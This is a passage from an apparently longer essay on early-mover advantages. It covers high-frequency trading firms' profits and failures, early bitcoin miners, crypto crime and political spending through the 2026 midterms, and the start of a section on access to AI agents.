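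Profits depended on a firm's speed relative to its rivals. This helps explain why competition did not erode those profits, since a newcomer that matches last year's fastest firm still loses to this year's. An earlier version of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* found that revenue was highly concentrated and did not become less so over five years. New entrants were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

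### Ordinary investors

Investors nevertheless pay much less to trade than they did when people traded on exchange floors. The best-known evidence comes from 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes for a few stocks at a time. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used this staggered rollout to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes in the market. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly in large stocks, and made quotes more informative.

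Smaller price steps, along with automation, lowered trading costs. In 2001 American exchanges finished switching the minimum price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent, which reduced the smallest possible spread from 6.25 cents to one cent.

Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the decline in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Automated market making probably saved investors a lot of money, but there is little sign that the later spending on speed saved them any more.

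### Medallion and the trading firms

Renaissance, the most successful early user of statistical prediction, had little to do with the speed race. James Simons, a mathematician and former Cold War codebreaker, founded the firm in 1982, and its Medallion fund opened in 1988. According to *The Man Who Solved the Market*, a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, from 1988 to 2018 the fund returned an average of 66 percent a year before fees and 39 percent after, and made more than $100 billion in trading profits.

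Medallion kept its lead for decades partly because it was secretive and had started collecting price data early. It also stayed small, because bigger trades would have moved prices against it. Renaissance held the fund to around $10 billion and paid out the profits. At 39 percent a year, $1,000 would grow to $27 million in 31 years, but no investor could leave the profits in the fund to compound. By 2005 Renaissance had also returned all the outside money, so the gains went almost entirely to its owners and staff. Its funds for outsiders did much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained 76 percent while the firm's main stock fund for clients lost about a fifth, so hiring brilliant people was evidently not enough to produce Medallion's returns.

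The largest gains now go to trading firms that combine market making with prediction. The 2025 revenues below come from Anirban Sen of Reuters (2026) and Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez's *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (2026) and two reports from the trade publication Hedgeweek, *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* and *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*.

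| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 | Latest figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | More than $40 billion by mid-August |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion in the second quarter |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $7.3 billion in the second quarter |

Jane Street beat the bank JPMorgan Chase by 11 percent in 2025 with only about 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Its average pay that year was $2.68 million.

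Speed can explain only part of this. The three firms took in about $64 billion in 2025, more than twelve times the estimate for latency arbitrage in all the world's stock markets. The figures are for different years, and the firms also race in bonds, currencies and futures, but the gap is very large. The firms also have a lot of capital, and some have arrangements to receive customers' orders from brokers. Virtu, another trading firm, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of its previous 1,238 trading days. Yet its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was about a tenth of Hudson River's. *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (Chmiel, 2026) reports the Virtu figure as $1.19 billion.

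Trading firms' profits also depend on luck and investments. Market makers earn more when prices swing widely, as they did in 2026 because of the war in Iran and turbulence in AI stocks. Jane Street's revenue also includes gains on its stakes in other companies. Private investments, mostly in the AI company Anthropic, added about $830 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). In July 2026 Jane Street lost about $15 billion, its first losing month in about a decade. Reuters linked the loss to the firm's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI, but Doherty and colleagues attribute only part of it to that stake and also blame bad bets on Asian shares.

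### Money in politics

Money from trading fortunes has gone to both American parties, sometimes from the same firm. Simons and Mercer each gave more than $20 million in the 2016 election cycle, Simons to Democratic causes and Mercer to Republican ones. Sam Bankman-Fried, who learned to trade at Jane Street, later gave heavily to Democrats from a cryptocurrency fortune.

Mercer became unusually close to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. He had put about $10 million into the news site Breitbart and had financed Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to target voters. His first choice, Ted Cruz, lost the Republican nomination. But in August 2016 Trump put Breitbart's chairman, Stephen Bannon, in charge of the campaign together with Kellyanne Conway, who had led a political committee that Mercer funded. These appointments are good evidence that Mercer had access to the campaign,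 but there is much less evidence that Cambridge Analytica changed many votes.

Ken Griffin, who founded Citadel Securities, has spent heavily on Republicans with mixed results. In 2020 he gave more than $50 million to defeat a plan to raise income tax rates on the rich in Illinois, and voters rejected the plan. The state's governor, the billionaire J. B. Pritzker, had spent about as much to support it, so money alone does not explain the result. Two years later Griffin gave $50 million to a candidate for governor who came third in the Republican primary.

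The clearest link between a trader's money and a new law is in Texas. Jeff Yass, a founder of the trading firm Susquehanna, wants public money to pay for private schooling. In late 2023 a group of Republican legislators helped block such a plan, and that December Yass gave Governor Greg Abbott $6 million, which Abbott's campaign called the largest single donation in Texas history. Abbott, who already supported the plan, then backed challengers against those legislators in a campaign that Yass's money helped pay for. Several of the legislators lost their primaries, and the plan became law in 2025.

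The traders have had mixed results with the government on matters that affect their own businesses. In 2021 Simons, Mercer and their colleagues settled a long dispute with the US tax authorities over Medallion's profits. Renaissance's investors heard that the settlement could cost as much as $7 billion. In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, dropped a proposal to make firms like Citadel Securities compete in auctions for small investors' orders. Citadel Securities had opposed the proposal, but the new administration was cutting financial rules generally and the SEC withdrew more than a dozen proposals that day, so it might well have dropped this one without any donations.

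### When the programs fail

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, at its lowest. According to the regulators' joint report, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

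High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and quickly began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings. This reselling counted as volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. The futures exchange then paused trading automatically for five seconds, and prices began to recover. In the stock market, many firms had withdrawn their quotes, leaving only absurd placeholder prices. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at a cent. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

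In a study of the crash, Andrei Kirilenko, one of Baron's coauthors, and his colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not start it but made it worse. Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. He had spoofed on the day of the crash, though it is doubtful that he could have caused it alone. After the crash, the exchanges introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks.

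A faulty software installation nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, on August 1, 2012. Its staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old, unused function, which the new orders switched on. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system made 4 million unintended trades in 154 stocks. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made them fail in the same way. The system had sent automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

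Knight lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued the company within days, and a rival bought it the following year. Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss, and the financial system continued to function.

### India and Jane Street

On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred four Jane Street companies from the country's markets over alleged index manipulation (National Stock Exchange of India, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025). SEBI alleged that Jane Street would buy large amounts of bank shares and futures in the morning, pushing up an index of bank stocks, while using options to make a much bigger bet that the index would fall. It would then allegedly sell the shares later in the day. On one day in January 2024, by SEBI's account, Jane Street lost about $7 million on the shares and futures and made about $88 million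 on the options.

SEBI put the unlawful gains at $567 million. SCC Online's *SEBI restrains JS Group from accessing securities market* quotes SEBI's preliminary finding of an "intent to take unfair and undue advantage." Jane Street denies this and says it was doing ordinary arbitrage, buying shares that were cheap compared with the options. The dispute is largely about the size of the trades. A trader seeking only to profit from a price gap would normally buy and sell similar amounts, but SEBI says the options position on that January day was about seven times as large as the share purchases.

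Individual investors are on the other side of many Indian options trades. SEBI reported in 2024 that 93 percent of individuals who traded futures and options over the previous three years had lost money. Large professional traders made most of the profits, and nearly all of those profits came from algorithmic trading. Few individuals would have made money even if Jane Street had not traded, given the fees they paid and the odds on their trades.

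SEBI let Jane Street return later in July 2025, after the firm deposited the disputed money. Jane Street appealed and asked for more of SEBI's documents. In September a tribunal told SEBI to explain why it could not provide them and to pause its hearings, according to Asianet Newsable. SEBI called the request for documents a delaying tactic. The case was still open in February 2026, when the tribunal adjourned another hearing, according to Business Today's *Jane Street vs Sebi* (2026).

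Jane Street earned about $2.3 billion in India in 2024, more than a tenth of its trading revenue. Its Indian revenue fell to about $500 million in the first half of 2025, but the firm still had a record year. One country's regulator could shut Jane Street out of a valuable market but do little to weaken its global position.

### Can an exchange stop the race?

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the trades at a single price. In the example above, the market maker would usually have time to cancel the stale offer. If not, the nine rivals would bid against each other for the 1,000 shares in the same auction. Since each knows the shares are worth $100.10, they would push the price up to about that level, and the market maker would lose almost nothing. A lead of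 10 microseconds would matter only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds of the period, a 1 in 10,000 chance. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also argue that batching would make small flash crashes less likely.

No major exchange had adopted the idea when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed it. Some European trading venues run short auctions, but alongside continuous trading, so they do not test what would happen if a whole market switched. In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its auctions, held every few seconds, with continuous trading. Budish, Robin Lee and Shim later argued that exchanges have little reason to change because they sell fast data feeds and colocation, which are worth much less if speed doesn't matter. This is the pattern Teece described, in which the owner of something everyone else needs takes part of the profit.

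Speed bumps are a milder remedy. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fiber, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This gives IEX time to update the prices of certain orders before a faster trader can trade at the old prices. Other speed bumps delay only traders who want to accept a quote, so that the market maker can cancel it first. The American futures regulator allowed one of these for gold and silver in 2019, but the SEC rejected one for stocks in 2020.

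A Canadian trial suggests that a speed bump can help one exchange at the expense of others. In 2015 TSX Alpha began imposing a delay of one to three milliseconds on most orders that accepted quotes. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf found that market makers on Alpha did better, but trading costs rose across the Canadian market. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates informed traders on the faster one, which could be one reason costs rose. If so, regulators would have a reason to change the rules for every exchange at once, which none has yet tried.

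### AI in trading firms

Trading firms have used machine learning for years, and they are now buying much more computing power. Iain Dunning, Hudson River's head of AI, said in 2026 that the firm's computing capacity would grow dramatically in 2027, according to Hedgeweek. Jane Street was an early investor in Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave, so it also profits from other companies' use of AI.

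Much less is public about the firms' use of AI agents. Agents could search for patterns, write trading programs and test them on old data, which is a large part of what researchers at these firms do. A language model that takes a second to respond is about 100,000 times too slow for a latency race. AI systems now do well in forecasting contests, but a good forecast earns nothing in a market if the price already reflects it. The firms keep their methods secret, and outsiders can't tell from record revenues in a volatile year how much AI contributed.

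High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund company, has used its trading profits to fund an AI laboratory. It bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. In 2023 Liang Wenfeng, who helped found High-Flyer, started DeepSeek with the company's money. In January 2025 DeepSeek released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model came close to the best American systems of the time.

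## Cryptocurrency, 2009 to 2026

The first users of bitcoin, the original cryptocurrency, needed only a home computer and an interest few people shared, whereas a firm entering high-speed trading needs expensive equipment and a lot of capital. Some of those early users became very rich, and crypto companies later spent heavily on American elections. But most early users who got rich did so by owning bitcoin, not by using it to do more, as a merchant could with a telegraph.

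### How the first users got so many coins

Thousands of computers, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's accounts. They store copies of a public ledger called the blockchain, which lists every payment. About every ten minutes, a new block of payments is added by one of many competing miners, whose computers guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle. A miner with 1 percent of the total computing power has a 1 percent chance of adding the next block. The winner gets a reward in new coins, the only way new bitcoin is created.

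An unknown person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched bitcoin in January 2009, with a reward of 50 coins a block. The reward halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. Miners created 10.5 million coins (50 × 210,000) in the first period, 5.25 million in the second and 2.625 million in the third. The total approaches 21 million but never exceeds it, so people who mined in the first four years received half of all the bitcoin there will ever be.

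New miners do not speed up the supply of coins, because the software makes the puzzle harder as total computing power grows. Someone with 1 percent of that power earned about 72 coins a day in 2010 and would earn about 4.5 today. A few good computers might have been enough for that share in early 2010, but now it takes warehouses full of specialized chips. If every miner doubles their computing power, each earns the same number of coins as before but pays more for electricity, just as traders gain no advantage over each other when they all buy a faster cable.

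*Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization* (Blackburn, Huber and colleagues, 2022) works out who mined the early coins, up to February 9, 2011, when one bitcoin first cost a dollar. Bitcoin users can have any number of addresses, which work like account numbers without names. The researchers linked addresses with the same owner by using patterns that the mining software left behind and users' careless habits, such as paying from several addresses at once. When they checked the links against forum posts in which people had revealed their addresses, more than 99 percent were right.

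Sixty-four people or groups had mined about 2.7 million coins, a little over half of those in existence. Nakamoto had mined 1.1 million, worth about $53 billion at early December 2026 prices. Earlier researchers had estimated that bitcoin had 75,000 users by then, but most of them could have mined only a little.

The second-largest miner, with 188,150 coins, was one of the first to use graphics chips, which guess much faster than ordinary processors. The miner lost this technological lead when others bought the same chips, but still owned the coins.

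Some early miners could also have spent the same coins twice, but they seem never to have done so. Anyone with most of the computing power can do this by rewriting recent payments, which is known as a 51 percent attack. Blackburn and colleagues found that Nakamoto and 28 others had each dominated mining for an hour or so at some point, but found no sign that any of them attacked. The researchers call this altruism, and in their laboratory games people often passed up a chance to profit at a group's expense. Self-interest could also explain it, because an attack would have damaged confidence in bitcoin, and the people best placed to attack owned a lot of it.

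### Mining coins and keeping them

Many early miners did not keep their coins. In May 2010 Laszlo Hanyecz paid 10,000 bitcoin for two large pizzas, the first known purchase with the currency. Another early miner, Michael Mancil Brown, went to prison after claiming to have presidential candidate Mitt Romney's tax returns and demanding $1 million in bitcoin for them. The coins Brown had mined would have been worth about $900 million by June 2022 if he had kept them.

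Other early holders lost the passwords needed to move their coins. James Howells, a Welsh computer engineer, has spent years trying to search a landfill for a discarded hard drive that held the key to about 8,000 bitcoin. Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, estimated in 2017 that between 2.8 and 3.8 million coins were permanently lost. Because of survivorship bias, the famous fortunes make being early look more rewarding than it was. Bitcoin's own success has the same effect, since most of the thousands of cryptocurrencies that followed it are now worth little or nothing.

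It is now harder to tell who owns bitcoin. At the end of 2020, 2,258 addresses each held at least 1,000 coins, and together they held almost half of all bitcoin. But *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) found that about half of these addresses belonged to exchanges and other companies that keep coins for their customers. Binance, the largest exchange, held 300,000 coins in its storage wallet in 2021. Counting addresses can also hide concentration, because one owner can spread coins over many addresses. Makarov and Schoar assumed that addresses that pay together in one transaction have the same owner, but a careful owner can avoid using them together.

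Excluding the companies, the top 1,000 investors held about 3 million coins, roughly 16 percent of the bitcoin in circulation, and the top 10,000 held about 5 million, roughly 27 percent. Some of these coins are probably lost, so fewer may be available to sell. A few large holders can still hurt small ones. Schoar told MIT Sloan that someone able to trade a hundred million dollars' worth can have a massive effect on the price.

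Bitcoin mining was even more concentrated than ownership. About 50 miners controlled close to half of the computing power at the end of 2020, and most of it was in China. Bitcoin works without any government's permission, but miners need electricity, which governments can cut off. In April 2021 a flood in a coal mine led the Chinese government to cut off electricity in part of Xinjiang for a weekend, and Bitcoin's total computing power fell by more than a third. A few months later China banned Bitcoin mining, and many miners moved to the United States and Kazakhstan.

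### Owning something is not the same as doing more

Someone who bought 1,000 bitcoin for $1,000 in February 2011 and then forgot about them gained no new abilities, but the coins were worth about $47.6 million on December 7, 2026.

Bitcoin pays no interest or dividends, so its owners make money only by selling to somebody who pays more than they did. Suppose Ann buys a coin for $1 and sells it to Ben for $1,000, and Ben sells it to Carla for $60,000. Ann and Ben have made $59,999 between them, all of it from Carla's money. Carla has a coin she can sell for $47,600 if the price holds.

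Buying bitcoin early clearly mattered. A coin bought at a dollar rose by the same percentage for a student as for a millionaire, so the buyers' other strengths cannot explain the percentage gain, though the millionaire could buy more coins. Bitcoin's owners get richer as more people want it, like people who bought farmland before a city grew around it. A merchant with a telegraph, by contrast, benefited from having a tool that rivals lacked, and lost that advantage once they had one too. Bitcoin owners' wealth gives them power only if they sell some coins, or borrow against them, and spend the proceeds on something else.

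By 2013, Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss owned about 1 percent of all bitcoin. They founded an exchange and later funded political campaigns. But they were already rich from a settlement with Facebook, which they had accused of stealing their idea.

### The companies in the middle

Exchanges, where people buy and sell cryptocurrency, earn a fee on each trade whether the price goes up or down. The early leader, Tokyo-based Mt. Gox, handled most of the world's bitcoin trading at its height. It failed in 2014 after about 850,000 bitcoins went missing, many of them stolen. Binance opened in 2017 and became the largest exchange within months. Golder and Tellis found the same pattern in consumer products, where pioneers often failed and much later entrants took over the market.

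Exchanges still depend on public enthusiasm. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, made a profit of $3.6 billion in the boom year of 2021, lost $2.6 billion in 2022 and made $2.6 billion in 2024.

Stablecoin issuers have a steadier business. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. A customer pays a dollar for each token, and the issuer invests the dollar, mostly in US government debt, and keeps the interest. An issuer with $100 billion of tokens in circulation would earn $4 billion a year at 4 percent interest. Tether, the largest issuer, reported a profit of about $13 billion for 2024. More than half came from this interest, and much of the rest came from a rise in the value of its gold and bitcoin.

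### People who bought later

Auer, Cornelli and colleagues (2022), in *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices*, studied how small investors used exchange apps in 95 countries between 2015 and 2022. They found that people joined after Bitcoin's price had gone up. A later version of the paper (2023) adds that about 40 percent of the new users were men under 35.

The price and the number of new users might have risen together for some other reason, such as good news about cryptocurrency. To check this, the researchers looked at China's crackdown on mining in 2021 and unrest in Kazakhstan in early 2022, which both lowered the price for reasons unrelated to demand for the apps. The results confirmed that changes in the price affect how many new users join.

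Auer and colleagues also found that the largest holders tended to sell while small investors were buying. Most of the small investors had probably lost money by late 2022, as many as 81 percent according to Kitco News' *Study shows FOMO drives crypto krill to Bitcoin whales* (2022). The figure is an estimate because the researchers could see when people downloaded an app but not what they bought.

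The share of investors who lost money also depends heavily on when it is measured. In November 2022 bitcoin cost about $17,000, after falling by three-quarters in a year. Someone who had bought at $40,000 in 2021 had lost more than half their investment at that point, had tripled it by October 2025, and had a modest profit in December 2026. The study is good evidence that small investors buy at bad times, but weaker evidence that most of them lose money in the end.

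### Who could do something new

Bitcoin did give some users the ability to pay strangers across borders without a bank that could refuse or reverse the payment. This is useful to people whose banks or national currencies are unreliable, and very useful to criminals.

Ross Ulbricht, who also mined bitcoin early on, opened the online drug market Silk Road in 2011. Buyers paid in bitcoin because they could not easily send cash to anonymous dealers, and card payments would have identified them. A US court later put the site's illegal sales at about $184 million. The FBI arrested Ulbricht in 2013, and he received a life sentence, but President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2025. Other markets soon replaced Silk Road. Makarov and Schoar traced payments from one of the largest, the Russian-language market Hydra, and found that they went mainly to exchanges that did not check customers' identities,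 which at the time included Binance. The money mixed with other customers' funds there and became almost impossible to follow.

Estimates of the criminal share of bitcoin use differ widely. Blackburn and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 46 percent of transactions, while Makarov and Schoar put illegal payments, scams and gambling together at less than 3 percent of volume. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts transactions and the second counts money. Makarov and Schoar also argue that the earlier method wrongly labeled many addresses as criminal, which is convincing because they identified far more of the businesses involved. Three-quarters of the volume they could trace involved exchanges and similar companies, so people mostly traded bitcoin rather than shopping with it.

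Even a small criminal share of the cryptocurrency market can be a lot of money. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's computer files and demand payment to unlock them. Chainalysis counted more than $1 billion in ransom payments in 2023 and about $800 million in 2024. But the public ledger limits what criminals can do with the money. In 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, paid a gang 75 bitcoin, and the FBI recovered most of it within a month.

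### North Korea

The North Korean government has probably gained more from cryptocurrency than any criminal gang. International sanctions keep the government out of the banking system. Banks can often stop or reverse a fraudulent transfer, but a thief who gets the keys to a crypto wallet can empty it in minutes.

In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. They had broken into the computer of a developer at a company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. They changed what Bybit's staff saw on screen, so the staff approved what looked like a routine payment.

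On October 29, 2026, hackers took $6.36 billion from Binance in the largest crypto theft so far. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group, which it calls TraderTraitor (Condon, 2026, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance*). Binance had enough in reserve to replace about 90 percent of the missing assets and promised to repay customers in full. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto payments, puts the country's total since 2017 at $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026.

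The Binance theft equaled 22 percent of North Korea's economic output in 2025, according to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026). TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* reports that companies and authorities have frozen about $2.7 billion of it. The rest would still be about 13 percent of a year's output, though the hackers will lose some of it to middlemen as they turn it into ordinary money. American officials say such thefts help pay for North Korea's weapons.

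To steal cryptocurrency, North Korea needed trained hackers, protection from arrest, and other people who had put billions of dollars into wallets, but it did not need to have owned bitcoin early.

### Bankman-Fried's donations

Sam Bankman-Fried got into cryptocurrency in 2017, eight years after bitcoin began. He made his first large profits by buying bitcoin in the United States and selling it for more in Japan. The price gap was much like those between cities in the 1840s. In 2019 he founded the exchange FTX, and within three years he was one of the largest political donors in the country.

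Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, gave about $40 million to campaigns and political groups for the 2022 elections, mostly on the Democratic side, and later said that he had secretly given a similar amount to Republicans. He met regulators, testified to Congress and supported a bill that would have regulated crypto trading in a way that suited FTX. The bill never passed. A group he funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who lost a Democratic primary in Oregon by a wide margin.

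In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but about $8 billion of it was missing. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had lent it to his own trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Prosecutors said that he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations. Many politicians gave away the money they had received from him, and he quickly lost his influence.

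### Fairshake and the stablecoin law

Crypto companies then took a more organized approach through Fairshake, a super PAC backed mainly by Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, including about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and critic of cryptocurrency who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, and Fairshake said he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts."

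It is doubtful that the advertising decided the election. Brown lost by less than 4 percentage points in a state that Trump won by 11, so he did much better than his party's candidate for president. The advertising may have lost him votes, but he might well have been defeated without it.

Fairshake also said that 91 percent of its candidates had won in 2024. A group that spent money on 80 candidates who were certain to win and 20 who had even chances would see about 90 of them win even if its money made no difference.

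In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first major American law on cryptocurrency. It requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar in cash or other safe assets, such as short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens. It also forbids them to pay interest to token holders. Banks wanted this ban because they feared losing deposits, but it also protects issuers from competing by sharing their income.

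The law passed easily, with votes from 18 Democratic senators and 102 House Democrats. Fairshake had shown it would spend tens of millions of dollars against an opponent, and lawmakers knew it had plenty left for the next election. But Republicans, who mostly favored the industry, had also won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and some Democrats thought imperfect rules were better than none. The donations probably made the law easier to pass, but nobody can say whether it would have passed without them.

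### The Trump family

Trump said in 2021 that bitcoin seemed like a scam. By 2024 he was courting crypto donors and promising to make the United States the world's crypto capital. Once he was back in office, the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, and he ordered the government to set up a reserve of the bitcoin it had seized from criminals.

Donald Trump's family also entered the cryptocurrency business. World Liberty Financial, a company the family helped launch in 2024, sells its own token and issues a stablecoin. Three days before his inauguration, Trump promoted a coin named after himself. Reuters estimated that the family earned about $800 million from cryptocurrency in the first half of 2025. Chainalysis counted more than 800,000 wallets that had together lost about $2 billion on the Trump coin by early February 2025.

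In 2025 an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi used $2 billion of World Liberty's stablecoin to buy a stake in Binance. World Liberty can earn interest on that money for as long as the tokens stay in circulation, about $80 million a year at 4 percent. That October Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had served four months in prison for failing to stop money laundering. The White House said that the previous administration had prosecuted Zhao as part of a "war on cryptocurrency," and that the president has no conflicts of interest. The deal gave Trump a reason to favor Binance, but it does not prove that he pardoned Zhao for that reason.

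The Trumps entered cryptocurrency about fifteen years after it began, but they made more from it than nearly all early adopters because they had a famous name and, from January 2025, the presidency.

### The 2026 midterms

The industry's political position weakened in the fall of 2026. In September the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, a broader bill that would settle which regulators oversee which parts of the crypto market. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress.

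Crypto groups spent more than $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had raised on the midterms (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Fairshake and its two affiliates spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats. The table combines those figures with some from White's (2026) *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

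| Race | Crypto spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | $64 million, against Sherrod Brown | Brown won |
| Nebraska Senate | $13.5 million, against Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |
| Illinois Senate, Democratic primary | $10.3 million, against Juliana Stratton | Stratton won |
| Kentucky Senate, Republican primary | Nearly $8 million, for Andy Barr | Barr won |
| Wisconsin, 1st House district | Nearly $2 million, for Bryan Steil | Steil lost |
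| Texas Senate | $1.4 million, for Ken Paxton | Paxton lost |

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner about 92 percent of the time. White, a critic of the industry who tracks its political spending, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Its total of 84 wins in 92 races was about one more than it would have had if its money had made no difference and the competitive races had been coin tosses.

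This does not prove the money was useless. Eighteen races are too few to reveal a modest effect, some of Fairshake's candidates were underdogs, and most were Republicans running in a bad year for their party. The money may also have done more in primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates and cannot choose by party. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries, including $30.8 million backing winners. Their one expensive success in November, Nebraska's Senate race, is weak evidence of influence because the state had elected only Republicans to the Senate since 2006.

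Supporting safe candidates can still make sense, since a senator who was going to win anyway may be grateful for the help. The threat of spending matters too, but it works only while politicians believe it. Brown's defeat in 2024 was a warning to other critics of the industry, but he won two years later even though the industry spent more against him than it had in 2024.

### Prices and rules in December 2026

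Bitcoin fell from more than $80,000 on the day after the 2026 midterms to below $41,000 by the weekend of December 5, its lowest price since January 2024. It then recovered to about $47,600, still 45 percent lower than at the start of the year, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin steadies above near-3-year low, but worries over AI risks persist* (2026). The steepest fall came after US agencies and technology companies warned that encryption had to improve, and investors feared that AI could help break the encryption that protects bitcoin. *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (Mawson, 2026) also mentions the Binance theft, uncertainty about American regulation and expectations of tighter monetary policy.

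The stablecoin law is due to take full effect by January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. The Clarity Act is stalled, and Lang and Price expect the industry to face investigations, particularly of its ties to Trump (*Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, 2026).

Geoff Kendrick, an analyst at the bank Standard Chartered, halved his forecast for the bitcoin price at the end of 2027 to $100,000. He thinks the danger is to old-fashioned wallets, not the blockchain. Many of the earliest wallets show their public keys on the ledger, and anyone who could work out the matching private keys could take the coins. Owners who still have their private keys can move their coins somewhere safer, but lost coins have to stay where they are. Nakamoto's 1.1 million coins are mostly in wallets that show their public keys.

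## Who got capable AI agents first

The companies that build the best AI agents use them first and then decide who gets them next. Bitcoin mining, by contrast, was open to anyone with a home computer in 2009.

### What an agent does

Suppose an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice. If the owner asks a chatbot, it lists likely causes and perhaps suggests a few lines of code. The owner still has to find the right file, make the change and see whether it worked. An AI agent does those steps too. It opens the shop's code, places a test order and reproduces the double charge. It edits the code and places another order, which has the right tax but is missing its discount. It tries a different edit, runs the shop's other tests and sends the owner a correction to approve.

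A chatbot and an agent may use the same language model, but the agent also has software that carries out each action the model chooses, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the job is done.

Long jobs magnify small differences in reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 95 percent, the chance is about 8 percent. Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the real difference is smaller, but a slightly better model can still be much more useful.

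Agents also let one person do many things at once. If an agent takes two hours to do a job and its owner takes ten minutes to check the result, the owner can keep twelve agents running.

### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides unequal access to agents into three parts. Availability is whether someone can use even one agent. An agent may be sold in a country but remain unavailable to many people there because they can't afford it or don't know how to set it up. Quality includes how well an agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how it tends to behave, and which tools it can use. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most for inequality, since an agent that can't get into a booking system or a database can only give advice. Quantity is how many agents a person or organization can run.

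Using more agents can partly make up for using weaker ones. Several weaker agents sometimes do better than one strong agent, especially if they use different models or have different roles. Copies of the same agent tend to produce overlapping work, so adding more of them soon brings little benefit.

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. Someone with many agents is more like the director of a workforce than the owner of a better tool. Agents can also compete directly with each other, for example by negotiating or bidding for their owners, so the result may depend on whose agent is better.

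Rich people have long hired staff, and trading programs have competed with one another for decades. But an agent can cost far less than an employee, and competition between machines could spread from stock exchanges to rents, salaries and insurance claims. Much of this is still a forecast, and Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly begun to measure automated negotiation or delegation on a large scale.

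### Employees first

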